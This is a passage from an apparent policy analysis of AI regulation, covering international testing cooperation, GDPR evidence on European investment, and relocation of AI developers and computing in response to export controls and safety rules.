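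Governments do share some technical work. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a network of ten members, including the EU, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not China. The network has completed its first guide to good practice, on making tests of AI models comparable. Its members have also tested AI agents together, and the EU's AI Office helped run the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

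This cooperation is useful, but it compares models rather than laws. A test can show that a model is good at hacking without showing whether a disclosure rule made its developer more careful. The members also limit what they will share. Canada's institute recommends openness in general but would withhold sensitive material on weapons, cyberattacks and ways around a model's safeguards, which is sensible but restricts learning about the worst dangers. The members have their own interests as well. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, says its AI centre will use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

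Even inside the EU, the arrangements for learning are incomplete. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, propose adapting the EU's open data policies so that authorities and companies can learn quickly from one another's attempts to apply the Act. *MARLA* (2026) observes that the Act's mechanisms for learning still lack a common framework.

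### Errors that nobody can correct

Learning by trial and error also requires the errors to be survivable. De Burca and colleagues themselves doubt that experimentalist governance will thrive when governments have serious conflicts of interest, nobody can penalise those who refuse to cooperate, and the costs of failure are "high and irreversible". Frontier AI arguably meets all three conditions.

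Rare disasters are a particular problem because they leave little evidence. Suppose that weak rules allow a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and that strict rules halve it. After ten years, a region with weak rules has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record and a region with strict rules has a 95 per cent chance. Most likely both would look safe, and the government with weak rules would see no reason to change them. If a catastrophe did happen and crossed borders, both regions would suffer, so their records still wouldn't show which rules were better. Regulators can instead study near misses, which are more common, but only if companies report them and governments share the reports.

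The best reply is that a mistake in a uniform rule affects everyone who follows it. Roberta Romano makes this argument about banks in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*. The Basel Accords, which set common international standards for bank capital, encouraged banks around the world to follow similar strategies. Those strategies turned out to be mistaken and contributed to a global financial crisis.

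The AI Act's history supports her point. The Commission's original 2021 proposal classified AI by its intended use, which made little sense for a model with thousands of uses. Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT had made the gap obvious. If every country had adopted the 2021 text, they would all have had the same gap. The Montreal Protocol made a similar mistake by encouraging substitutes that spared the ozone layer but turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) recount this case in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* and warn that a badly designed global institution for AI could be worse than none, because it would be hard to reform and might block better efforts.

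Variety can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on how many sets of rules a dangerous model has to pass. Suppose that three regions each have a rule with a 20 per cent chance of missing a certain danger, and that the rules fail independently.

| Situation | One uniform rule | Three different rules |
|---|---|---|
| One model faces all three regions' rules, and its developer fixes any danger found | 20% | 0.8% |
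| Three models each face one region's rule, and one disaster harms everyone | 20% | 48.8% |

The percentages are the chance that the danger gets through. Variety helps a great deal in the first row, because all three rules have to fail (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). In the second row a single failure is enough, so having three different rules makes the danger more likely to get through. A model sold worldwide is closer to the first row, unless the developer fixes the problem in only one region. A model used only in-house, or sold only at home, is closer to the second.

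Real rules are also less independent than this. The EU, South Korea and the American states all use computing power to decide which models need the most attention. A model that became dangerous through better training methods rather than more computing power could fall below all their thresholds, although the European Commission can still single out a model below the EU's threshold. Almada calls this danger "regulatory monocultures", meaning laws that look different but fail together because they rely on the same concepts.

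A common minimum standard for dangers that cross borders, with freedom to experiment above it, would keep some of the benefits of variety while limiting the damage from the weakest rules. Romano's somewhat similar proposal for banking would let countries depart from the Basel rules if their peers approved, but they would lose that permission if monitoring showed that the departure made the global financial system riskier. For AI, no international body has the authority to refuse the United States or China such permission.

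## Does regulation decide where AI is developed?

Europe has far fewer AI models, and far less AI investment and computing power, than the United States, where rules are lighter. This is consistent with strict rules pushing AI development elsewhere, but Europe and the United States differ in many other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the rules caused.

### Where the models, money and chips are

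The most complete figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Its count of notable models uses a list from the research group Epoch AI, which picks models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. For American and Chinese computing power, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. The EU's share of computing power is a rougher figure from a chart by the bank MUFG, *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026).

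| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | $20.9bn |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 639 |
| Share of AI computing power | 72% | about 10% | under 5% (EU only) |

Europe includes Britain in the first three rows. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so some models count for more than one country. The investment figures leave out state money, a large omission for China, where government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

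The shares of computing capacity are the least certain. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated China's share at 15 per cent, using a list of known computing clusters. But that list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, according to Pilz and Rahman's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Every estimate puts the United States at around three quarters.

Europe had about a third as many newly funded AI companies as the United States, but only 7 per cent as much investment. Rules don't seem to stop people from founding companies there, though they could still discourage the investors who would help those companies grow.

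The table can't show that rules caused any of this, and the link between strict rules and AI development weakens when more countries are compared. Light rules are evidently not enough to create an AI industry. Japan, whose AI statute contains no fines, attracted $1.1 billion in investment in 2025, slightly less than Belgium. Britain, which the AI Act doesn't cover, attracted $5.9 billion, compared with $4.4 billion for France, and each produced one notable model. However, Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so it isn't lightly regulated in every respect.

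A weak AI industry may be a cause of strict rules rather than a result, because a government with few AI developers has less to lose by regulating them.

### What the GDPR did to European companies

Researchers isolate the effect of a rule by comparing companies it affects with similar companies it doesn't, before and after it starts to apply. They can make few such comparisons for the AI Act so far, because its main duties for high-risk systems haven't begun and the Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026.

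Investors may have reacted before then, because they knew the law was coming, but the AI boom makes such a reaction hard to detect. Stanford HAI reports that private investment in AI rose by 160 per cent in the United States in 2025 and by 7 per cent in Europe. Most of the money worldwide went into a small number of deals, including OpenAI's $40 billion funding round, which cannot plausibly be attributed to the AI Act. A more promising approach would be to compare European start-ups in high-risk areas, such as hiring software, with European start-ups that the Act barely affects, and then check whether the same gap opened up between their American counterparts.

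The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so researchers have had much longer to study it than the AI Act. It is an imperfect stand-in because it covers personal data in every industry and has no special rules for powerful models. But it is a strict European law, personal data is an important input to AI, and critics of the AI Act often cite the GDPR as a warning.

**Data and computing.** *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) uses records from a large cloud-computing provider that show how much data tens of thousands of companies stored, and how much computing they used, each month from 2015 to 2021. It compares domestic companies in the EU with domestic companies in the same industries in the United States. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among the American companies from the change among the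 European ones to remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

Two years after the GDPR took effect, European companies were storing 26 per cent less data than comparable American ones and using 15 per cent less computing. The researchers estimated that an average increase of 22 per cent in the cost of data would explain this behaviour, ranging from 15 per cent in manufacturing to 28 per cent in software. Companies couldn't easily make up for expensive data by buying more computing, because they need the two together.

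However, data accounts for only 23 per cent of what companies spend on data and computing combined, and both are a small part of most companies' costs. Overall production costs therefore rose by about 0.6 per cent in software, 0.2 per cent in services and 0.1 per cent in manufacturing. Across the EU, that still comes to about €18 billion a year. Draghi's claim that the GDPR made data about 20 per cent more expensive is close to the estimated rise in data costs, but on its own it makes the burden seem larger than it is.

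The rise in the price of data would affect an AI start-up more than a furniture maker. If data made up 10 per cent of the start-up's costs, a 28 per cent price rise would increase its total costs by nearly 3 per cent. The rise was smaller for larger companies and those that used computing most productively, which suggests that it would affect frontier developers least.

The study can't show whether any companies relocated. It leaves out multinationals, the companies best able to move work between continents. It also measures only running costs, so it doesn't capture products that companies decided not to make.

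In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47 per cent.

The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that the missing apps included ones many people would have used. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages launches prevents successful apps as well as failures. Using a model of the app market, the researchers estimate that consumers' benefit from apps would be about a third lower in the long run.

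The design behind these results is weaker than the cloud study's. The GDPR protects people in the EU wherever the developer is based, so there were hardly any unaffected apps for comparison. Anything else that changed in the Play Store around May 2018 could explain part of the drop. In the same study's survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already given up, so it probably understates the losses. Even so, it suggests a much smaller effect than the loss of a third of all apps.

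That wide reach also means a developer with European users had little to gain by moving abroad. The study is therefore evidence that a strict rule can shrink an industry, but it provides little evidence on whether such a rule causes developers to relocate.

Relocation should be easiest to see in venture capital, since an American fund can choose a company in Boston over one in Berlin. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) studied deals from 2014 to 2019 in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* The latest version of their paper uses a "triple difference". They take the change in financing for European industries that depend heavily on data and subtract the change for European industries that don't, which removes the effect of anything that made Europe as a whole less attractive, such as a weak economy. They then subtract the same difference for the United States,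 which removes the effect of worldwide changes in investors' interest in data-heavy companies.

In data-heavy European industries, the number of funding rounds with American investors but no EU investors fell by 19.2 per cent in relative terms. American funds also became less likely to invest alone or lead a group of investors in these industries.

An earlier version had different figures, which are still cited. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises that version as finding that EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 per cent relative to American deals, and that the amount invested fell by 13 per cent, or about $1.6 billion a year. ITIF, the think tank that criticises the AI Act's costs to American companies, repeats these numbers. They compare Europe with the United States as a whole, so they are more likely to reflect differences unrelated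 to data.

The 19.2 per cent fall counts only rounds without an EU investor, so part of it may reflect American funds investing alongside EU partners rather than leaving Europe. The earlier version found that the share of European deals with both American and EU investors rose by 37 percentage points. American funds seem to have wanted a local partner who understood the rules. The earlier version also found no significant fall in deals by EU investors, and the American retreat eased over time. But companies raising money for the first time lost the most, and any future European rival to OpenAI would have to start as one of them.

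Most of the other research that Demirer and colleagues review reached similar conclusions, finding fewer new apps, less venture investment and more concentration in online advertising. One exception is a study by Zhuo and others, which found no short-term effect on the formation of internet infrastructure.

**Scale.** Effects of this size can't explain much of the transatlantic gap. Suppose that European rules had cut all private AI investment in Europe by 19.2 per cent, which is generous, since the estimate covers only one kind of deal in the most exposed industries. Without the rules, Europe would have attracted

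$20.9 billion ÷ (1 − 0.192) ≈ $25.9 billion

in 2025. That is 9 per cent of the American total instead of 7.

The calculation could understate the effect because it treats each year separately. A start-up that never gets funding doesn't train the engineers who would found the next one. Frontier AI also depends on so few companies that losing one would matter more than losing many ordinary firms. Studies that average across companies over two or three years would miss such a loss.

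### Rules that attract data centres

Some rules draw activity into a country. If a law makes it difficult to send personal data abroad, companies have a reason to process the data at home, which requires data centres. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, tested this with data-centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. They graded each country's privacy law on a seven-level scale and examined openings after a country first adopted restrictions at least as strict as the GDPR's. By 2024, 71 countries had done so.

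The effect depended on how close a country's industries were to the final consumer. In countries where they were relatively close, and therefore probably handled more personal data, about 1.3 additional data centres opened per year, an increase of a third. Countries whose industries mostly supplied other businesses saw no measurable change. For all countries together, the estimated increase was 21 per cent, but this was so imprecise that the true effect could easily be zero.

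Kässi and Lehdonvirta checked several other explanations. Cryptocurrency mining facilities, which hold almost no personal data, did not multiply. They should have if governments had been subsidising data centres while tightening privacy laws, since mining could benefit from similar policies. Neighbouring countries did not lose data centres either. The increase was larger where electricity was cheap, which is consistent with companies weighing the cost of processing at home against processing abroad.

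The main result is somewhat fragile. The researchers grouped the countries separately by type of industry, GDP and population, and only the grouping by industry produced an effect that was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

The finding is compatible with the fall in computing that the cloud study measured, because European companies can use less computing in total while doing more of it at home. But it doesn't show that privacy laws attract AI development. It is based on a count of data centres, which vary enormously in size. Germany has 529 data centres and China 449, according to Stanford HAI, yet China has far more AI computing power. Companies also like to put the servers that answer customers' requests near those customers, but they can train a model thousands of miles away.

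The AI Act doesn't require anyone to keep data or train models in Europe, so it gives developers no comparable reason to locate there. It also gives them little reason to leave, since it applies to any developer that sells in the EU, wherever they are based.

### Other explanations for Europe's position

Bradford, the law professor behind the theory of the Brussels effect, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe's digital rules are not the main reason it has produced so few large technology companies. She blames a fragmented single market, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws and attitudes that punish failure, and a poor record of attracting skilled immigrants. If she is right, Europe could still be far behind after repealing these rules.

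Her point about capital has the most support in the data. Venture investment in the EU has averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP a year, compared with 0.7 per cent in the United States, and since 2013 American venture funds have raised about $800 billion more than European ones, as NBER reports. This fits the table, where Europe has plenty of new AI companies but little money for them. Capital matters more for frontier models than for most software, because a developer must pay for enormous amounts of computing before it knows whether the model will sell.

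EU regulation sometimes helps reduce fragmentation. The GDPR replaced a directive that each member state had implemented through its own, differing national law. A start-up selling in ten member states benefited from having one text to follow, even if that text was stricter.

Europe's expensive energy, which Draghi emphasises, may matter less than it seems. Lokshin's World Bank paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) models trade in AI computing across 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent. Most of the cost is hardware, which has a world price. Draghi's figure of up to 40 per cent for electricity is a share of a data centre's operating costs, which exclude the purchase of chips.

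In Lokshin's model, modest problems with regulation, finance or trust can cancel out the advantage of cheap power. He lists stable regulation and enforceable data rules among the things buyers want, so the EU could do fairly well on legal predictability if it stopped revising its deadlines. But these results come from a model he fitted to data, not from observing what happened when a country changed its rules.

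Energy seems to influence where in Europe companies build AI data centres. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the continent will have around 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026, compared with 29.6 gigawatts worldwide a year earlier. Most of the European capacity is in the Nordic countries, where power is relatively cheap. The GDPR applies there as it does in Germany, so it can't explain why the Nordic countries are ahead.

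The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, including an 80 per cent drop in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). American investment in AI still more than doubled in 2025. Most of the researchers who came earlier are still there, so a fall in immigration would take years to weaken the industry. The same delay makes it hard for Europe to catch up by admitting more researchers now.

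Existing companies also have a large advantage. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All five are American and were large before the GDPR applied. A company that already has data centres, customers and profits can finance a frontier model without venture capital, which very few European companies can do.

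The GDPR studies are the best evidence against Bradford's argument that the choice between regulation and innovation is a false one. They show that a strict digital rule can reduce investment and the number of new products, so there is some trade-off. But the measured effects are small compared with the gap between the EU and the United States, so Bradford can still be right about the main causes of that gap.

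Another reply is that regulation and shallow capital markets interact. A compliance bill that an American start-up could pay from a large funding round may bankrupt a European one that raised a tenth as much. Shallow capital markets would then make the same rule more harmful in Europe than in California, and both explanations could be true. This is plausible and consistent with the finding that small companies faced larger increases in the cost of data.

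Regulation also includes bankruptcy law, immigration law and the national rules that divide the EU's single market. Bradford's argument therefore suggests that law helps decide where companies develop AI, but that laws written for technology companies matter less than general laws on bankruptcy, hiring and raising money.

### Two checks: California and China

California has a binding law on frontier models, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are still based there. According to Stanford HAI, the state attracted $218 billion of private AI investment in 2025, over three quarters of the American total and about ten times as much as all of Europe. This suggests that a binding rule on frontier AI is not enough by itself to drive developers out.

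California's example shows only that a light law, mostly about disclosure, didn't break up a strong cluster of AI companies in its first year. The investment figures are for 2025, before SB 53 applied, although investors had known since the fight over the 2024 bill that the state might act. The example doesn't show what a licensing requirement would do, or whether the same law would deter developers from going to a place that had no AI developers. In Silicon Valley, engineers, investors and former colleagues are all within an hour's drive, and a company might accept a good deal of regulation to stay near them.

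California has a much smaller role in computing than in research. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the world's largest AI data centre. Its predecessor opened in the same area in August 2024, a year before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so the law can't be the reason for that location. Developers need land and electricity for their chips, and they look for both well outside the state where most of their researchers live.

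China requires chatbots to be registered before launch, which makes it a tougher test of the idea that strict rules prevent development. Chinese developers still released 30 notable models in 2025 and make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI. A country can evidently require checks before launch and stay close to the frontier.

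But nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without the checks, and they might have been further ahead. The rules exempt research that the public can't use, so they delay releasing a product more than building a model. Chinese companies also get state funding and face little competition at home from American chatbots, which may more than make up for the cost of compliance. A European start-up has neither advantage, so China's experience is a poor guide to what the same rules would do in Europe.

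Access to chips also complicates the comparison. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and domestic production can't fill the gap. Epoch AI expects the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. If Chinese developers are behind, the chip shortage is a more obvious reason than China's requirement to register chatbots.

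Export controls are regulation too, and they may affect where AI is developed more than any safety law does. They limit access to chips, which developers can't do without, while a safety law mostly adds to the cost of selling. The Chinese developer Moonshot reportedly looked into using European data centres to get access to Nvidia chips (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*). If the report is right, Europe's rules deterred the company less than the shortage of chips at home did.

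## Do companies move to escape AI rules?

A developer can move its headquarters or computing abroad without much effect on national totals for investment and models. Journalists have documented several such moves by AI companies, in nearly all cases to try to get around chip controls or investment limits rather than AI safety laws. The clearest exception involved self-driving cars.

### What can move

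A company can move its legal seat, staff, computing, testing or first release separately, and each move changes its exposure to different rules.

| What moves | Rules the company may leave behind | Rules that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Limits on foreign investment; some company, tax and privacy law | AI Act duties for anything sold in the EU |
| Staff | Local employment law, including whistleblower protection | Duties attached to the model |
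| Computing | Limits on which chips can enter a country; possibly copyright law on training | Rules on the finished model; export controls that follow the chips |
| Testing | Local permits for tests in public places | Rules on selling the tested product |
| First release | Local rules, until the product arrives | All of them, once it does |

Most relocations are pointless for a developer that wants European customers, because the AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU that sell there. Rules on what a developer does before selling a model are easier to avoid by moving. California's SB 53 defines a developer by the models it trains, regardless of where it is located, but the state would find it much harder to investigate the in-house models of a company with no offices or employees there. The duties easiest to avoid by moving are therefore those that deal with a model escaping its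 developer's control during internal use.

### Manus

The best-known relocation in AI is that of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research with little human input. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). That December, Meta said it was buying Manus for about $2 billion and that the start-up would close its Chinese operations.

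Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, suggests two possible reasons for Manus's move from China to Singapore, both of them American rules. The United States largely bars investment in Chinese AI, and the Treasury had reportedly looked into an earlier funding round that included the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark. A Singaporean company could also hope for easier access to Nvidia's advanced chips. Neither rule concerns how safely an agent behaves. Manus also didn't need to leave China to avoid registering its product, because China requires registration only for services offered to the public on the mainland.

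China still had power over Manus after the company moved. Officials opened a review, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. In March 2026 they barred its two co-founders from leaving the country, as The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) recounts, and in April the National Development and Reform Commission ordered the parties to undo Meta's acquisition. The commission gave no reasons, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). It had authority over the deal because Manus had built the product in Beijing and Wuhan, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*.

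Manus is now independent again. In October 2026 Butterfly Effect raised more than US$500 million in a round co-led by two Chinese investment firms, Boyu Capital and IDG Capital (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026; the title uses Singapore dollars). The company left China but has reportedly considered a joint venture incorporated there, which could lead to a listing in Hong Kong in 2027 or later.

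Other Chinese companies had tried the same thing. TikTok put its international headquarters in Singapore and still faced a ban in the United States. The fashion retailer Shein became Singaporean but had not managed to list its shares anywhere by April 2026. Duncan Clark, a consultant who once advised Alibaba, concluded that "if you start in China, you stay in China", according to IBTimes UK. Gordon points out that founders may respond by starting their companies abroad. If so, China's order will push future companies out of the country, and counts of relocations won't include them because they will never have relocated.

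### Chinese computing in South-East Asia

Chinese developers have moved their computing abroad much more than their offices. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but until November 2026 it mainly controlled where the chips went, not who used them over the internet. Chinese companies could therefore legally rent Nvidia chips in a Thai or Malaysian data centre (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Data-centre staff told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many firms train their models abroad and run them at home, which takes less computing power (carried by Wallstreetcn as *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, "Risks are rising for Chinese companies that use South-East Asian computing").

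According to the same article, contracted data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. Not all of that serves Chinese customers. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes billions of dollars in pledges from both American and Chinese companies, which want land, electricity and access to local markets. It also describes a region that advertises its neutrality between the two powers. But Chinese firms dominate the rental market, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026).

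US officials paid more attention in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that scored nearly as high as the latest American systems. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with banned Nvidia chips and had used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as quoted in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot didn't respond to a request for comment. Buying the servers would have broken American rules, but renting computing power abroad was generally legal at the time.

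The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, closed most of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) described the aim as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to

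12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips, so Garcia Herrero is probably right that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre. The rule also counts the chips in linked data centres together, and whether it covers a customer depends on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Data centres that already serve customers covered by the rule have 90 days to get a licence.

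A week before the rule appeared, Chinese developers were hurrying to secure Nvidia capacity because they expected new limits, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). In *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, Hess (2026) describes Moonshot's reported search for European capacity as use of a loophole in American law. Tom's Hardware adds that the company mainly wanted to run its models there but also asked about training clusters. Within days of the announcement, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, The Information reported in *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

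This is strong evidence that law can affect where developers put their computing. A gap in the rules attracted them to a region, and at least one gave up a large contract there when the gap closed. But the rule these developers were avoiding limits what Chinese companies can build, however careful those companies are. The developers wouldn't have faced stricter safety duties if they had trained in Beijing, because China's measures exempt work that the public can't use.

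Offshore computing still matters for safety because data centres are one of the few places where a government could see what a developer is training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that computing providers keep records of large customers, verify their identities, and cut off those who break the rules. Providers can probably tell whether a customer is training a model and how much computing it has used, but without access to the customer's code and data, they can't check which safety tests it ran. The scheme depends on many countries joining, because AI work could otherwise move to countries with weaker oversight.

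South-East Asia's boom makes that worry more realistic because it shows that developers will train models abroad when they have enough reason to. The November rule introduces part of what Heim and colleagues wanted. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). However, the rule applies to customers based on their nationality rather than the danger of what they train, so it doesn't cover an American or French developer that trains a risky model in Malaysia.

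### The Gulf

The huge data centres planned in the Gulf might seem like another way around the rules. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about two and a half times what Europe 2031 forecasts for all of Europe by the end of 2026. OpenAI and its partners plan to use the first gigawatt. Saudi Arabia is building on a similar scale through Humain, a state-owned company.

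There is little sign that safety law played a part. The Gulf offers cheap energy, state money and fast construction, and training a model there does not exempt it from the AI Act. The projects also depend on American permission. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved Humain and G42, the Emirati company behind the campus, to each receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The new rule restores licence requirements for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the Emirates.

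Physical control of model weights is the more serious safety concern. If a developer stores a frontier model's weights in a foreign data centre, the host government could in principle seize them, whatever the developer has promised in its safety framework.

### Threats to leave, and one departure

AI companies have threatened to leave strict jurisdictions more often than they have left. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't comply with the draft AI Act. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and the company has since opened several offices there and signed the Code of Practice.

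In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor later vetoed, could make engineers and entrepreneurs leave the state. Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, replied that moving wouldn't help because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. When SB 53 became law a year later, the big developers stayed. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of the state's scrutiny of its plan to restructure as a for-profit company, a matter of charity law rather than AI rules. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave.

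Elon Musk announced in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and the social network X from California to Texas, but he blamed a law on schools and children's gender identity. He supported SB 1047, California's proposed AI safety bill.

Uber is the clearest case of a company moving to avoid a safety rule on AI. In December 2016 it began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without a state permit. The permit cost $150 and required companies to report crashes and the occasions when a human had to take over. California revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber sent its cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them with "wide open roads". In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe.

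In its 2019 report on the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. It also listed Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. A California permit might not have saved Herzberg, but it would have given regulators information about how the cars were performing.

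Uber could leave easily because the rule covered testing on Californian roads, not the sale of a product. It had no paying customers to lose, and it could move its cars by lorry. Frontier developers' internal tests are even easier to move, since they need only computers and staff. If a state made those tests expensive, Uber's example would be more relevant than the developers' acceptance of SB 53, which mostly requires documents.

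### How governments hold companies in place

China and the United States both use export controls to influence where AI companies operate, but they control different things, and the United States mainly controls chips. Its November rule formally removed a January 2025 control on exporting model weights, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. The rule also favours companies with American headquarters. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, but qualifying American companies are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction, as Morrison Foerster explains. This exemption gives cloud companies in those countries a new reason to want an American parent.

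China controls technology, people and capital. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

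The draft could make it harder for other companies to do what Manus did. A start-up with a listed technology might need a licence to take it to Singapore, so the government could block the move beforehand instead of ordering a buyer to undo a deal months later. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable, so the draft's effect depends heavily on how officials interpret the list. In April, Beijing was also considering requiring AI companies to get approval before seeking American investment, according to a Bloomberg report that Gordon cites.

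US rules make it difficult for a Chinese developer to rent advanced chips abroad, and Chinese rules may now also make it difficult to place a restricted model on foreign servers.

These controls could protect AI safety rules, though neither government designed them for that purpose. A government that can stop its developers from leaving has less reason to fear that its safety rules will drive them out, which weakens one cause of a race to the bottom. China has considerable power to keep its companies from leaving, while California has almost none, since nothing in American law prevents a developer from moving to Texas.

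Controls on location are also hard to enforce. American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing to Chinese firms from South-East Asian data centres, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, which was still unresolved when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head (ABC News). The department's authority over remote computing is also unclear, because Congress wrote its powers with physical goods in mind. A bill to settle the question passed the House of Representatives in January by 369 votes to 22 but had not passed the Senate when the department issued the rule.

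### Choosing a regulator inside the EU

Companies can also look for an easier regulator without leaving the EU. The AI Act requires every member state to set up or join a regulatory sandbox for supervised testing. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that if national authorities interpret the Act differently, innovators may choose the most convenient authority, which she calls "sandbox arbitrage". Governments have a reason to compete, because an early and helpful sandbox can attract AI companies.

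The potential gain is limited, however. Authorities can't relax the Act's rules inside a sandbox, and a company that completes the programme gets no legal presumption that its product complies. Taking part is voluntary, and a company worried about confidentiality can follow technical standards instead. Ahern thinks the sandboxes may have trouble attracting companies.

The Act does offer participants one valuable benefit, protection from fines if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Lenient guidance in one country could therefore protect a company that a stricter authority would have punished. A product approved there could then be sold across the single market. Ahern wants the Commission and the board of national representatives to issue common guidance to prevent this.

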